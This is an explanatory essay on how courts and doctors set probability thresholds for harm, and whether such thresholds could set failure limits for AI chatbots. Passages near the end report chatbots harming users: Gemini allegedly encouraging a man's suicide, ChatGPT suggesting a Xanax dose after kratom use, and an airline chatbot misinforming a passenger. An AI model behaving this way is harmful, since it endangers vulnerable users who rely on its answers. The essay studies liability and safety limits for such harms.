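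The average estimate was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second, although the patients were the same. Among participants with a fairly consistent threshold for forced treatment, the median threshold was 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second. Both thresholds are about three fifths of the way along their scales. Decisions changed much less, with participants favouring forced treatment in 49% of cases on the first scale and 40% on the second. Participants seem to have known roughly which patients worried them without having a particular probability in mind. Slovic and Monahan obtained similar results from forensic clinicians, so expertise did not remove the effect of the scale.

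About 20 American states can detain some sex offenders indefinitely after they finish their prison sentences if they are likely to reoffend. Iowa defines "likely" as more likely than not, Minnesota's courts require "highly likely", and Texas had no definition when Knighton, Murrie and colleagues conducted the study reported in *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (2014).

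The researchers surveyed 153 of the 168 jurors from 14 trials in Texas, right after they had reached their verdicts. They asked whether an offender with a given chance of committing a new sex crime was "likely" to commit one:

| Chance of a new sex crime | Jurors who called it "likely" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% |
| 15% | 81.7% |
| 25% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% |

Knighton and colleagues suggest that the jurors were thinking more about how terrible the crime would be than how probable it was. Under the formula, a 1% threshold would make sense if releasing a future offender were 99 times as bad as detaining someone who would never reoffend. But it would make the legal test almost useless for telling offenders apart. About 3.2% of sex offenders released from Texas prisons were charged with a new sex offence within roughly five years, so the average released sex offender would count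 as likely to reoffend.

The figures are weaker evidence about the general public than they may seem. All 14 trials had ended in commitment, so every juror had just helped to detain someone. The questions didn't specify a time period, and they always began with 1% and went up, which may have pulled the answers down. Some jurors may also have misunderstood percentages. Jurors may have adjusted their threshold to fit their verdict, because someone who has just voted to detain a low-risk offender has a reason to say that a low risk is enough. In trials where experts had reported a fairly low risk score, 74% of jurors called a 1% chance "likely", compared with 31% where the score was high.

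Specialists have proposed a threshold much closer to that of the 26 judges. Virginia changed its commitment law in 2008 to require a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm in the near future. In *Understanding and Applying Virginia's New Statutory Civil Commitment Criteria*, Cohen, Bonnie and Monahan (2008) say they think a one-in-four risk is enough to meet this standard, especially if the harm could be fatal. They also discuss a depressed man who shot himself in the chest and has a one-in-ten chance of seriously harming himself again within days, which they think justifies detaining him for further evaluation. They admit that clinicians can't tell one in four from one in ten, and use the numbers only to make their judgments easier to discuss.

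### A "very substantial risk" in Massachusetts

A Massachusetts case shows how the standard of proof can change while the risk threshold stays the same. *In the Matter of G.P.*, which the state's Supreme Judicial Court decided in 2015, began when a mother asked a court to commit her daughter, who was addicted to heroin. State law allowed commitment for up to 90 days if the addiction created a "likelihood of serious harm". The statute defines that phrase as a substantial risk of certain kinds of physical harm to the person or others, or a "very substantial risk" of injury because the person's judgment is too impaired to protect themselves.

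The same definition of dangerous applies to people with a mental illness, whom a court can commit repeatedly and without a final date. For them, the state must prove the likelihood of harm beyond reasonable doubt. The judges held that "clear and convincing" evidence, which means the facts must be "highly probably true", was enough for a single 90-day period. A longer loss of liberty therefore requires greater certainty about the facts.

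The judges then said that a "very substantial" risk is more than a "substantial" one, but they did not give a percentage. They focused on what the evidence must show: how badly the drug has impaired the person's judgment, how likely an injury is as a result, and whether anyone nearby could protect the person. The harm must also be imminent. For a "substantial" risk, they took this to mean days or weeks rather than months, and they considered timing even more important for a "very substantial" one.

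Almost anyone addicted to heroin has a significant risk of overdose, so if that risk were enough, nearly all of them would meet the threshold. The judges therefore required strong and specific evidence that an overdose was imminent and highly probable. Witnesses said that G.P. had pushed her mother and talked of killing herself, but mostly did not say when or how seriously. The judges thought this evidence was too weak to justify detaining her.

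The ruling made the time period much clearer but gave no percentage, so another judge could still set the threshold at 20% or 60%.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence law has no fixed risk threshold. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone is hurt as a result, and what is reasonable depends partly on how easy the harm was to prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause, the owner should take the precaution when *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

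Suppose that an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of breaking loose and causing $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $50 a day. If an attendant would prevent the accident, the owner is negligent not to employ one who costs $20 a day, but not one who costs $80. The benefit of a precaution is the expected loss it removes, so an attendant who would prevent only half of such accidents provides a benefit of $25 a day.

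The formula's result for a chatbot depends on whether the cost of a precaution grows with use. The pharmacy's chatbot causes one serious injury per 25 million replies, so at the £500,000 per injury used earlier, the expected loss is 2 pence per reply. The formula would not require a pharmacist to check each reply at 50 pence, however many customers the chatbot had, because the cost and the benefit would both grow in proportion to the number of replies.

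A one-off repair is different because its cost doesn't grow with the number of replies. Suppose engineers could make the filter recognise misspelt drug names for £30,000, preventing a tenth of the injuries. The benefit would be 0.2 pence per reply. The original pharmacy sends 2 million replies a year, so it would gain £4,000 a year and could reasonably skip the repair if it expected to replace the chatbot within five years. The international chain sends 2 billion replies a year and would gain £4 million. Under the formula, the chain would be negligent if it skipped the repair and the pharmacy would not, although their chatbots fail at the same rate per reply.

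The chain made one design decision for all its customers, so the cost of the repair should be compared with the total loss the repair would prevent. A one-in-25-million risk to the particular customer who is suing is therefore no defence in itself. Conversely, deploying a chatbot that fails fairly often isn't necessarily negligent under the formula if every available precaution, including withdrawing the chatbot, would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

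The customer still has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, which means showing it is more likely than not that the chain left out a reasonable precaution and that this caused her injury. Causation could be difficult to prove if she might have taken too many tablets anyway. The trial therefore involves two probabilities, the tiny chance of harm before the event and the chance, which she must show is above 50%, that the chain's omission caused the harm.

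Courts seldom put figures into the formula. Juries usually have to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and Hand himself doubted that anyone could measure most of the quantities. His formula is more useful for showing which facts matter than for producing a limit on *p*. (A doctor's duty to tell patients about the risks of treatment raises a different question, because a patient may want to know about a risk that nobody could have reduced.)

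### Chatbots in court

Courts and tribunals have decided the best-known chatbot cases on what a company did or knew, with little attention to how often its system fails. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, a finding that did not require knowing how many other passengers had received correct answers.

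*Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, concerns a man who died by suicide. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the complaint filed by the man's father, which alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself so that his son and the chatbot could "be together". The father argues that the product was defective, that Google failed to warn users and that Google was negligent. A court would have to decide whether these allegations are true.

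The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the man's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that nobody restricted it. If that is right, the average failure rate across all Gemini users would be a poor defence, because the relevant probability would be the chance of harm to this user, given what the flags revealed about him. A company can have a very low *p* overall and still neglect a user it had strong reason to think was in danger.

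Lior suggests that courts could build on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1970s case about a patient who told his therapists that he meant to kill a woman and then killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. "Serious danger" is another threshold with no numerical probability attached. Lior counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and another 17 that permit therapists to warn.

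The same question arose after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. Its rule required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, and OpenAI judged that her conversations did not meet that standard. As Lior describes it, the rule covers timing and severity but sets no minimum probability of harm. The attack came about eight months after the suspension, so even if OpenAI had predicted it accurately, the risk might not have counted as immediate.

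A looser rule might have led to a warning, but it would also lead to reports on many harmless people. Suppose one user in a million will commit serious violence, and users flagged by a classifier are 1,000 times as likely to do so. Reporting every flagged user would then send the police to 999 harmless people for each dangerous one. Human reviewers could narrow the group, but Lior doubts that they have the expertise to predict violence, which is difficult even for trained therapists.

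Lior wrote in April 2026 that courts had not yet worked out who is liable when AI causes harm. She favours starting with a narrow duty that applies to conversations a company's systems have already flagged. A broader duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring conversations, hoping to avoid liability for dangers they didn't know about. She expects courts to reject that defence now that the danger of serious harm is clear.

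## How medicine sets thresholds for risk to patients

In medicine, a probability of harm that is low enough for one decision can be far too high for another. Australia's highest court held a surgeon negligent for not warning a patient about a risk of roughly 1 in 14,000, which counts as "very rare" on a European medicine leaflet. The leaflet describes how often a side effect happens, whereas the court was deciding what a patient has to know before agreeing to surgery. Doctors use other thresholds to decide whether to send someone home from hospital or start a treatment, and ethics boards use another to decide whether a child can take part in research.

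### What "common" and "rare" mean on a leaflet

The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information for medicines gives each word for the frequency of a side effect a numerical range:

| Word | Share of patients who have the side effect |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| Rare | From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
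| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 |

*Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, guidance from Croatia's medicines regulator, HALMED, traces the frequency scale to CIOMS III, a working group on drug safety information. A company can also write "not known" if it can't estimate the frequency from the available data. The Commission's guideline forbids general reassurances such as "well tolerated".

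These categories don't determine whether a side effect is acceptable. Patients may accept a cancer drug that very commonly causes headaches, while a cold remedy that very rarely causes liver failure could be unacceptable. The scale only standardises descriptions of frequency, and it does this badly because most readers take the words to mean much higher frequencies than regulators do.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomised trials in which people read short leaflets that gave the frequency of a side effect either in words or in figures. People who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the figure. For "rare" the difference was about 10 points, even though a rare side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

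*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its frequency at 18% on average, at least 180 times too high. Those who read the figure instead estimated 2.1%, still more than 20 times too high. Figures help a great deal, but many people misjudge a risk even when they are given the figure. Between 9% and 50% of participants who received figures gave the correct probability in the trials that reported this result.

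Printing the word beside the number doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which seeing both raised people's estimates of the risk of every side effect tested, compared with seeing the number alone. Choosing different words may not help either. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean 9.9% of the time, and they suggest that no word may be suitable for rare side effects.

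People seem to use the words the same way when they choose them themselves. In *Public thresholds for antidepressant effectiveness and adverse drug reaction rates*, participants rated how often antidepressants cause various side effects on a five-point scale from "very rare" to "very frequent". On average they placed nausea in the middle, at "occasionally", about two steps below its actual category. They may have underestimated how often it occurs, or they may have thought it affects, say, one patient in five and called that occasional, although officially anything above 1 in 10 is very common.

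The wording can affect how people feel as well as what they believe. In a trial described by Yang and colleagues, all the participants took a placebo. Among those who read the standard description of side effects, 54.5% blamed symptoms on the tablet, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive description. There is less evidence on whether better wording reduces harm to patients. Most of the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined used imaginary prescriptions, and Yang and colleagues found no study showing that better leaflets had reduced medication errors or injuries.

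### Risks a patient has to know about

For a long time, English courts largely let the medical profession decide which risks a doctor should mention before an operation. A doctor who didn't mention a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. In *Sidaway*, a 1985 case about a spinal operation with a 1–2% risk of nerve damage, most of the judges in the House of Lords kept this approach, though they disagreed about its limits.

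An American appeals court rejected the rule that doctors need only disclose the risks that doctors usually disclose in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). A 19-year-old had become paralysed after an operation on his back. His surgeon knew that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis but had not told him, and had assured his mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The judges reasoned that patients have the right to decide on their own treatment, so what they need to know can't depend on what doctors usually say.

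In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), a US appeals court held that a risk is "material", and the doctor must disclose it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding on treatment. Materiality depends on how often the injury occurs and how bad it is, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material. The court found "no bright line" between significant and insignificant risks, and left a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was large enough to require disclosure.

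The 1-in-14,000 risk comes from the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood. A surgeon offered to operate on that eye to improve its appearance and probably restore some sight. The operation triggered sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, and she lost the sight in it. The condition followed about 1 in 14,000 such operations, perhaps slightly more often in patients with an old injury like hers.

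Whitaker had questioned the surgeon "incessantly" about possible complications, and had asked whether someone could cover her good eye to protect it during the operation. She never asked specifically whether surgery on one eye could damage the other. Some doctors testified that they would have mentioned the condition only if asked that exact question. The judges called this opinion curious and upheld an award of more than $800,000.

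The judges used the test from *Canterbury* but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would consider it significant. Whitaker's questions had made clear that she would. Other complications of the operation were more common, but the 1-in-14,000 complication was the only one that could leave her blind in both eyes. A patient with two healthy eyes might reasonably have cared less about the same risk, because losing one eye would still leave the other.

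In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the outcome depended on which event's probability the judges considered. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby, and her son was born with cerebral palsy. Women with diabetes had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her doctor didn't mention this risk because it seldom led to a grave injury. About 1 in 500 of these emergencies damaged the baby's arm nerves, and the chance of oxygen loss causing cerebral palsy or death was below 1 in 1,000.

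The Scottish courts had considered the tiny chance of a grave injury and ruled for the hospital. The UK Supreme Court instead considered the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency that was frightening and dangerous for the mother even if the baby was unharmed. (ISO 14971 similarly separates a hazardous situation from harm.) A planned caesarean section would have avoided the emergency at very little risk. The doctor had also testified that she did not tell women with diabetes about shoulder dystocia because they would ask for a caesarean. Her expectation that they would ask was strong evidence that the risk mattered to patients.

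The judges concluded that the materiality of a risk "cannot be reduced to percentages" because it also depends on how the injury would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives are. They acknowledged that this makes lawsuits harder to predict, but thought protecting patients' choices was worth the uncertainty. The professional guidance they cited similarly requires doctors to tell patients about a serious outcome even if the risk is very small, and about minor complications if they are frequent.

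A doctor's duty to disclose risks has limits. A doctor can stay silent if telling the patient would itself seriously damage her health, but not merely because she might refuse the treatment. In *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, which had also decided *Canterbury*, ruled for a dental surgeon because the patient had not shown that the law required him to disclose the risk. Under *Canterbury*, a patient can win damages only if she shows that the undisclosed risk injured her and that a prudent person who knew about it would have refused the treatment.

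A doctor must tell the patient about material risks, and the patient then decides whether to accept them. None of these rulings limits the size of the risk itself. If Whitaker had been told about the 1-in-14,000 risk and agreed to the operation anyway, the surgeon could have gone ahead without making it safer.

### How many cardiac events doctors will accept missing

The nearest medical counterpart to a limit on failures per interaction is a limit on the miss rate for chest pain in emergency departments. Americans make more than 7 million emergency visits a year for chest pain, and as few as 10% of these patients have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019, *Time to Move On*). Once the tests look normal, the doctor must decide whether to send the patient home. The miss rate is the share of patients sent home who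 have a major adverse cardiac event, such as a heart attack or death, within a set period, usually 30 days.

*What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) surveyed clinicians about the miss rate they would accept. Later research generally concludes from such surveys that clinicians accept a rate under 1%. For example, *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, a study of low-risk patients, cites an international survey in which most physicians would accept sending patients home if more than 99% of those patients avoided a cardiac event.

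Many clinicians want a lower rate than that. In *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021) asked people at a 2018 emergency medicine conference what risk they would accept. Most were uncomfortable even with a very low risk, though the respondents were attendees who chose to answer and may not represent emergency doctors in general. A follow-up, *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022), surveyed people at the 2021 conference to see whether new guidelines from the American College of Emergency Physicians had changed the answers.

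Keeping a patient in hospital can also do harm. Samuels and colleagues warn that a very low accepted miss rate leads to unnecessary admissions. Patients admitted unnecessarily can catch infections, fall, or undergo procedures they don't need because a test was wrong. Admitting everyone with chest pain would reduce the miss rate to zero but would probably injure some patients. Alley and Mahler (2015) report that Kline and colleagues used this trade-off to calculate that a 2% miss rate should be acceptable, because below that level of risk further testing does at least as much harm as it prevents.

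Actual miss rates are often higher than the rates doctors say they would accept. Alley and Mahler cite an earlier study that found a miss rate of 2–4% for heart attacks and unstable angina. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* describes a planned trial in Asia. The researchers expected 3% of patients sent home under usual care to have a cardiac event within 30 days, and they would count a faster method as no worse if its rate was up to 1.5 percentage points higher. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, family doctors wanted to miss only 0.1–1.0% of cases. The studies it cites found actual miss rates of 0.7–2% in regular surgery hours and 8.2% in a small group of patients, some seen outside those hours.

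The miss rate also depends on what counts as an event. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the 926 patients whom doctors sent home had an event under a broad definition, which included planned operations on the heart's arteries and scans that showed a serious narrowing. Counting only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures would have reduced the rate to 0.5%, so the same decisions would meet a 1% limit only under the narrower definition. The researchers preferred the broad definition because a narrowed artery can cause a heart attack later.

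Life-threatening events are rarer still among patients at especially low risk. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2015) reported an estimate that they occurred in 1 in 1,817 of the chest pain patients who met one study's criteria. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.5%, because the researchers selected patients differently and looked for events in hospital.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether a method meets a 1% limit. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026) tested four scores that sort chest pain patients by risk, using answers the patients had entered on a computer:

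| Score | Patients rated low risk | Patients with an event | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-MACS | 286 | 2 | 0.70% |
| D-HEART | 416 | 4 | 0.96% |
| EDACS-ADP | 346 | 4 | 1.2% |
| HEART | 406 | 6 | 1.5% |

T-MACS and D-HEART appear to meet the limit, and the other two appear to exceed it. But at 95% confidence, two events in 286 patients are compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.5%, and six in 406 with a rate as low as about 0.5%. The researchers therefore advise caution.

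The same scores missed between 3 and 9 of every 100 patients who did have an event. This is much higher than the miss rate of around 1% because the two rates have different denominators, as in the audit of the Ash chatbot. The 1% is a share of the patients a score rates as low risk, most of whom were never going to have an event.

Some of the events counted in the miss rate would have happened even if the patients had stayed in hospital, so the rate overstates the harm that sending patients home causes. It also leaves out the harm to patients who stay in hospital unnecessarily.

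### When the chance of disease justifies treatment

Kline's 2% follows an approach that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in the 1970s. Under their approach, a doctor who still isn't sure, after every useful test, whether a patient has a disease should treat if the probability of disease is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the treatment would help a patient who has the disease and how much it would harm one who doesn't.

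Let *d* be the probability that the patient has the disease. The benefit is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is for having had the treatment. The doctor should treat when

*d* > harm / (harm + benefit).

The rule follows from comparing the mistake of treating a healthy patient with the mistake of failing to treat one who has the disease. The formula for intervening against "likely" harm in law follows from the same kind of comparison.

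*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* scores each possible outcome, with higher scores for worse ones. An undetected disease scores 95 and a treated one 15, so the benefit of treatment is 80. An unnecessary intervention scores 5 and leaving a healthy patient alone scores 0, so the harm is 5. The risk threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 5.9%.

For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, the average score is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 with treatment and 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 without, so treatment is better because its score is lower. At a 3% chance, the averages are 5.3 with treatment and 2.85 without, so the doctor should wait. A doctor who treats patients right at the threshold will treat 16 healthy people for each one who has the disease. That is reasonable on these scores because missing a benefit of 80 is 16 times as bad as causing a harm of 5.

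Often the doctor can also order another test. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009, a teaching note) extends the calculation to this choice. Suppose a test detects 90% of patients with the disease, wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and causes harm of 0.5 on the same scale, for example from radiation. The doctor treats everyone who tests positive.

Compared with leaving the patient alone, testing gains *d* × 0.9 × 80, because the test catches 90% of those who are ill. It loses (1 − *d*) × 0.1 × 5 through unnecessary treatment, plus 0.5 for the test itself. The gain exceeds the loss when *d* is above about 1.4%. A patient with a lower chance of disease is better off going home untested, even though some of these patients will be ill. By a similar calculation, treating straight away is better than testing when *d* is above 32%.

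This calculation can produce an acceptable miss rate, whereas a survey only records what doctors are comfortable with. The result depends on the test's accuracy and safety. If the test were harmless, the lower threshold would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%, and a doctor would have less justification for sending home a patient with a 1% risk. The threshold wouldn't fall to zero, because wrong results would still lead to unnecessary treatment.

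The scores are the weakest part of the method because someone has to decide that an undetected disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, and patients may disagree. A patient who would find the side effects twice as bad should have a threshold of 10 / (10 + 80), or 11%, instead of 5.9%.

The probability must also refer to the right event. *The threshold model revisited* points out that the rule fails if the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the calculation then counts that outcome twice. The paper derives a separate threshold for the probability of the outcome, and this threshold is never higher than the one for the disease. Using one threshold in place of the other can change the decision. The distinction between disease and outcome resembles the one between a failure and the harm it may cause.

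### Research that doesn't benefit the child

The treatment rule assumes that the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. A child who gives blood for a study of healthy children gets no medical benefit and is too young to give legal consent. American regulations therefore limit the risk directly. An ethics board can approve federally funded research of this kind if it judges the risk to be "minimal" or a minor increase over minimal (Resnik, *Making Sense of the Undue Burden Interpretation of Minimal Risk*). The child's parents must also give permission (California Healthline, *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees*).

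The regulations define minimal risk as risk no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This definition includes no number, only a comparison, and ethics board members apply it very differently. When researchers asked the chairs of American ethics boards to classify an allergy skin test, 23% called the risk minimal, 43% a minor increase over minimal, and 27% more than a minor increase. One board could therefore approve a study that includes this test while another rejects it.

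The bioethicist David Wendler and colleagues have tried to base these judgments less on intuition and more on figures from daily life. A board would estimate the probability of each harm that a research procedure could cause and compare it with the probability of an equally serious harm from an ordinary activity, such as playing sport or riding in a car. Suppose, with invented figures, that an afternoon of football gives a child a 1 in 10,000 chance of a broken bone and a 1 in 5 million chance of death. A procedure with a 1 in 50,000 chance of an injury as serious as a broken bone and a 1 in 1 million chance of death would pass the comparison for injury but fail the one for death, whereas a board that looked only at the total number of injuries would approve it.

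The comparison still depends on whose daily life is the baseline. In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, Binik rejects the two usual answers, healthy children and the children in the study. The second would let researchers expose children to more risk because they already face more than others, for example by living beside a busy road or undergoing painful hospital tests every week. The choice of activity matters too, since a board that compares a procedure with a car journey will permit a higher risk of death than one that compares it with an hour of reading.

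## Whether legal and medical thresholds can set limits for AI

A developer that needs a limit on *p* could try to borrow one from a court or a hospital instead of defending a number of its own. The reasoning would run like this:

1. Courts and doctors have settled how probable harm must be before it counts as likely or unacceptable.
2. An interaction with an AI system poses the same question.
3. So an AI system whose failure rate is below their threshold is safe enough.

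This argument is a reconstruction, as are the objections and replies below that are not attributed to a court or an author. It is appealing because judges and doctors deal with real injuries and did not choose their thresholds to help AI systems pass.

### Whether courts and doctors have settled a threshold

The thresholds differ so much that a developer could find one to suit almost any chatbot. A 10% chance of persecution can support a claim for asylum, while a surgeon may have to mention a 1 in 14,000 chance of blindness. A single word can also stand for several thresholds. In the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an Australian appeal about a harbour fire, the judges noted that earlier courts had used "probable" to mean more likely than not, fairly likely, or anything above a bare possibility, and that sometimes the word seemed to add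 nothing.

A court can also treat a fairly low probability as a serious risk. In *Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered the death of Melanie Rabone, a 24-year-old who had entered a psychiatric hospital voluntarily after attempting suicide. Her doctor let her go home for two days, and she killed herself on the second day. The court held that the hospital had failed to protect her from a "real and immediate" risk to her life.

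*‘Rabone’ and four unresolved problems in mental health law* (Szmukler, Richardson and Owen, 2013) reports that the expert whose estimate the court accepted put the risk at about 5% on the day she left, 10% the next day and 20% the day after. He called this "low to moderate". Another expert had put the risk at 70%. The legal test contains no percentage. *Human right to be detained* (Rahman and Wolferstan, 2013) explains that a "real" risk is significant and not fanciful, and an "immediate" risk is present and continuing.

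These differences arguably follow a pattern. The threshold falls as the harm gets worse and rises as unnecessary intervention does more harm, so a developer could look for a decision with similar stakes and copy its threshold. But the copied threshold is less useful because, to find a matching decision, the developer must first work out how bad each kind of mistake is, and by then it has most of what it needs to calculate a limit directly.

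For some harms there may be no suitable threshold to copy. A 1% limit on missed heart attacks, for example, offers little guidance on how often a chatbot can be allowed to deepen someone's delusions. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) note that safety engineering has traditionally dealt with physical harm, which is easier to observe and measure. They want AI developers to include psychological harm too, but not broad social harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, which they think current safety methods can't handle.

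### One known patient and many strangers

The judges in *Rabone* considered one woman's history, whereas a safety case sets a rate for a system used by people its developer has never met. A risk that sounds modest for one person can mean many deaths across a large group. Szmukler and colleagues report about 120,000 psychiatric admissions in England in 2009, and a London study suggests that preventing suicide was the main reason for about a fifth of them. If hospitals had sent 25,000 such patients home at a 5% risk each, the expected number of deaths would have been 1,250. There were 84 suicides among all psychiatric in-patients that year, including those on leave.

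Szmukler and colleagues use these figures to question the experts' estimates. Even if all 84 deaths were among patients admitted mainly to prevent suicide, the rate in that group would be about 1 in 285. The experts could reply that Melanie Rabone was in much greater danger than the average patient in the group. A safety case has the same problem when it applies an average *p* to a user whose messages show that she is in unusual danger.

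The contrast between one patient and many strangers is weaker for medicine than for law. A hospital that accepts a 1% miss rate is also setting a rate for a procedure before it knows who the patients will be. Regulators have also based standards for machines on human performance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that both the United Nations and the European Union rules it examines use human driving performance as the baseline for automated vehicles. But that baseline comes from people doing the same job, not from a probability used in an unrelated decision, such as when to detain a patient or grant asylum.

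Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that is acceptable for each person stays acceptable when millions of people face it. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (2017) discusses Tom Dougherty's argument that two common beliefs conflict. One is that we shouldn't give small benefits to many people instead of saving someone's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death in order to give that person a small benefit. If a chatbot's reply had a 1 in 250 million chance of killing the customer, each customer might sensibly accept that risk for a quick answer, but giving 250 million customers quick answers would kill about one of them.

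A related dispute is whether to judge a rule by the risk each person faced beforehand or by the injury somebody eventually suffered. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both views and proposes counting both the risks people live with and the harms that occur. A safety case can similarly set separate limits on individual and societal risk.

### Consent, duty and shared mistakes

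A medical risk is acceptable partly because the patient has agreed to it. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* distinguishes risks that we may impose on others only with their consent from risks that we may impose without it. According to *Towards Identifying an Upper Limit of Risk* (2020), it is generally accepted in research ethics that people who can't consent should face only low risks unless they might benefit directly.

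The pharmacy's customers benefit from its answers, and they could consent to the risk if the pharmacy told them how often the chatbot gets doses wrong. Consent is harder to get when a carer asks about a relative's medicines, because the relative takes the tablets and bears the risk, perhaps without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Some hospital patients also bear risks they haven't consented to. The judges in *Rabone* contrasted psychiatric patients with surgical patients, who accept the risk of an operation by giving informed consent, but Szmukler and colleagues object that many patients on general wards can't consent because of delirium or dementia. Medicine therefore needs other ways to protect these patients.

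One such protection is the professional's duty of care. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a special duty to Melanie Rabone because she was vulnerable and under its control, and it had assumed responsibility for her. A pharmacy has almost no control over the people who use its chatbot. It may still have an ordinary duty to take reasonable care, but what that duty requires of AI developers is less settled.

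*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes basing developers' duty of care on standards and reasonable practice. It cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Many tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By that reasoning, a developer couldn't defend a high failure rate just by showing that competitors' chatbots failed as often.

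It is also unclear what "reasonable" means for a machine. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the Changing Lanes newsletter, raises this objection to holding automated cars to the standard of a professional driver. Koopman and Widen suggest asking whether the same behaviour would be negligent in a human driver and, if so, holding the manufacturer responsible. This test works best where people already do the machine's job and courts have judged how well they do it.

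Doctors also make more varied mistakes than copies of one model, which all share the same faults. A hospital's 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how badly the chatbot could fail on a single day.

### What pharmacists owe their customers

Pharmacists offer a closer comparison for a chatbot that gives advice about medicines. Some lawyers argue that American courts have already worked out most of the duties such a chatbot should have:

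- In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy's computer warned that a prescribed painkiller was unsafe for a customer with a recorded allergy, but the pharmacist overrode the alert. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn the customer or her doctor. It considered how foreseeable and likely the injury was, and how little effort a telephone call would take.
- In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling prescriptions for a dangerous drug when the customer gets through it unreasonably fast.
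- In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that had chosen to provide information about a drug had to make it complete. CVS had left out a significant side effect.

These rulings might apply to cases like the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, in 2025. Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether Xanax would help his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose of Xanax. He died hours later with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his body, and his parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

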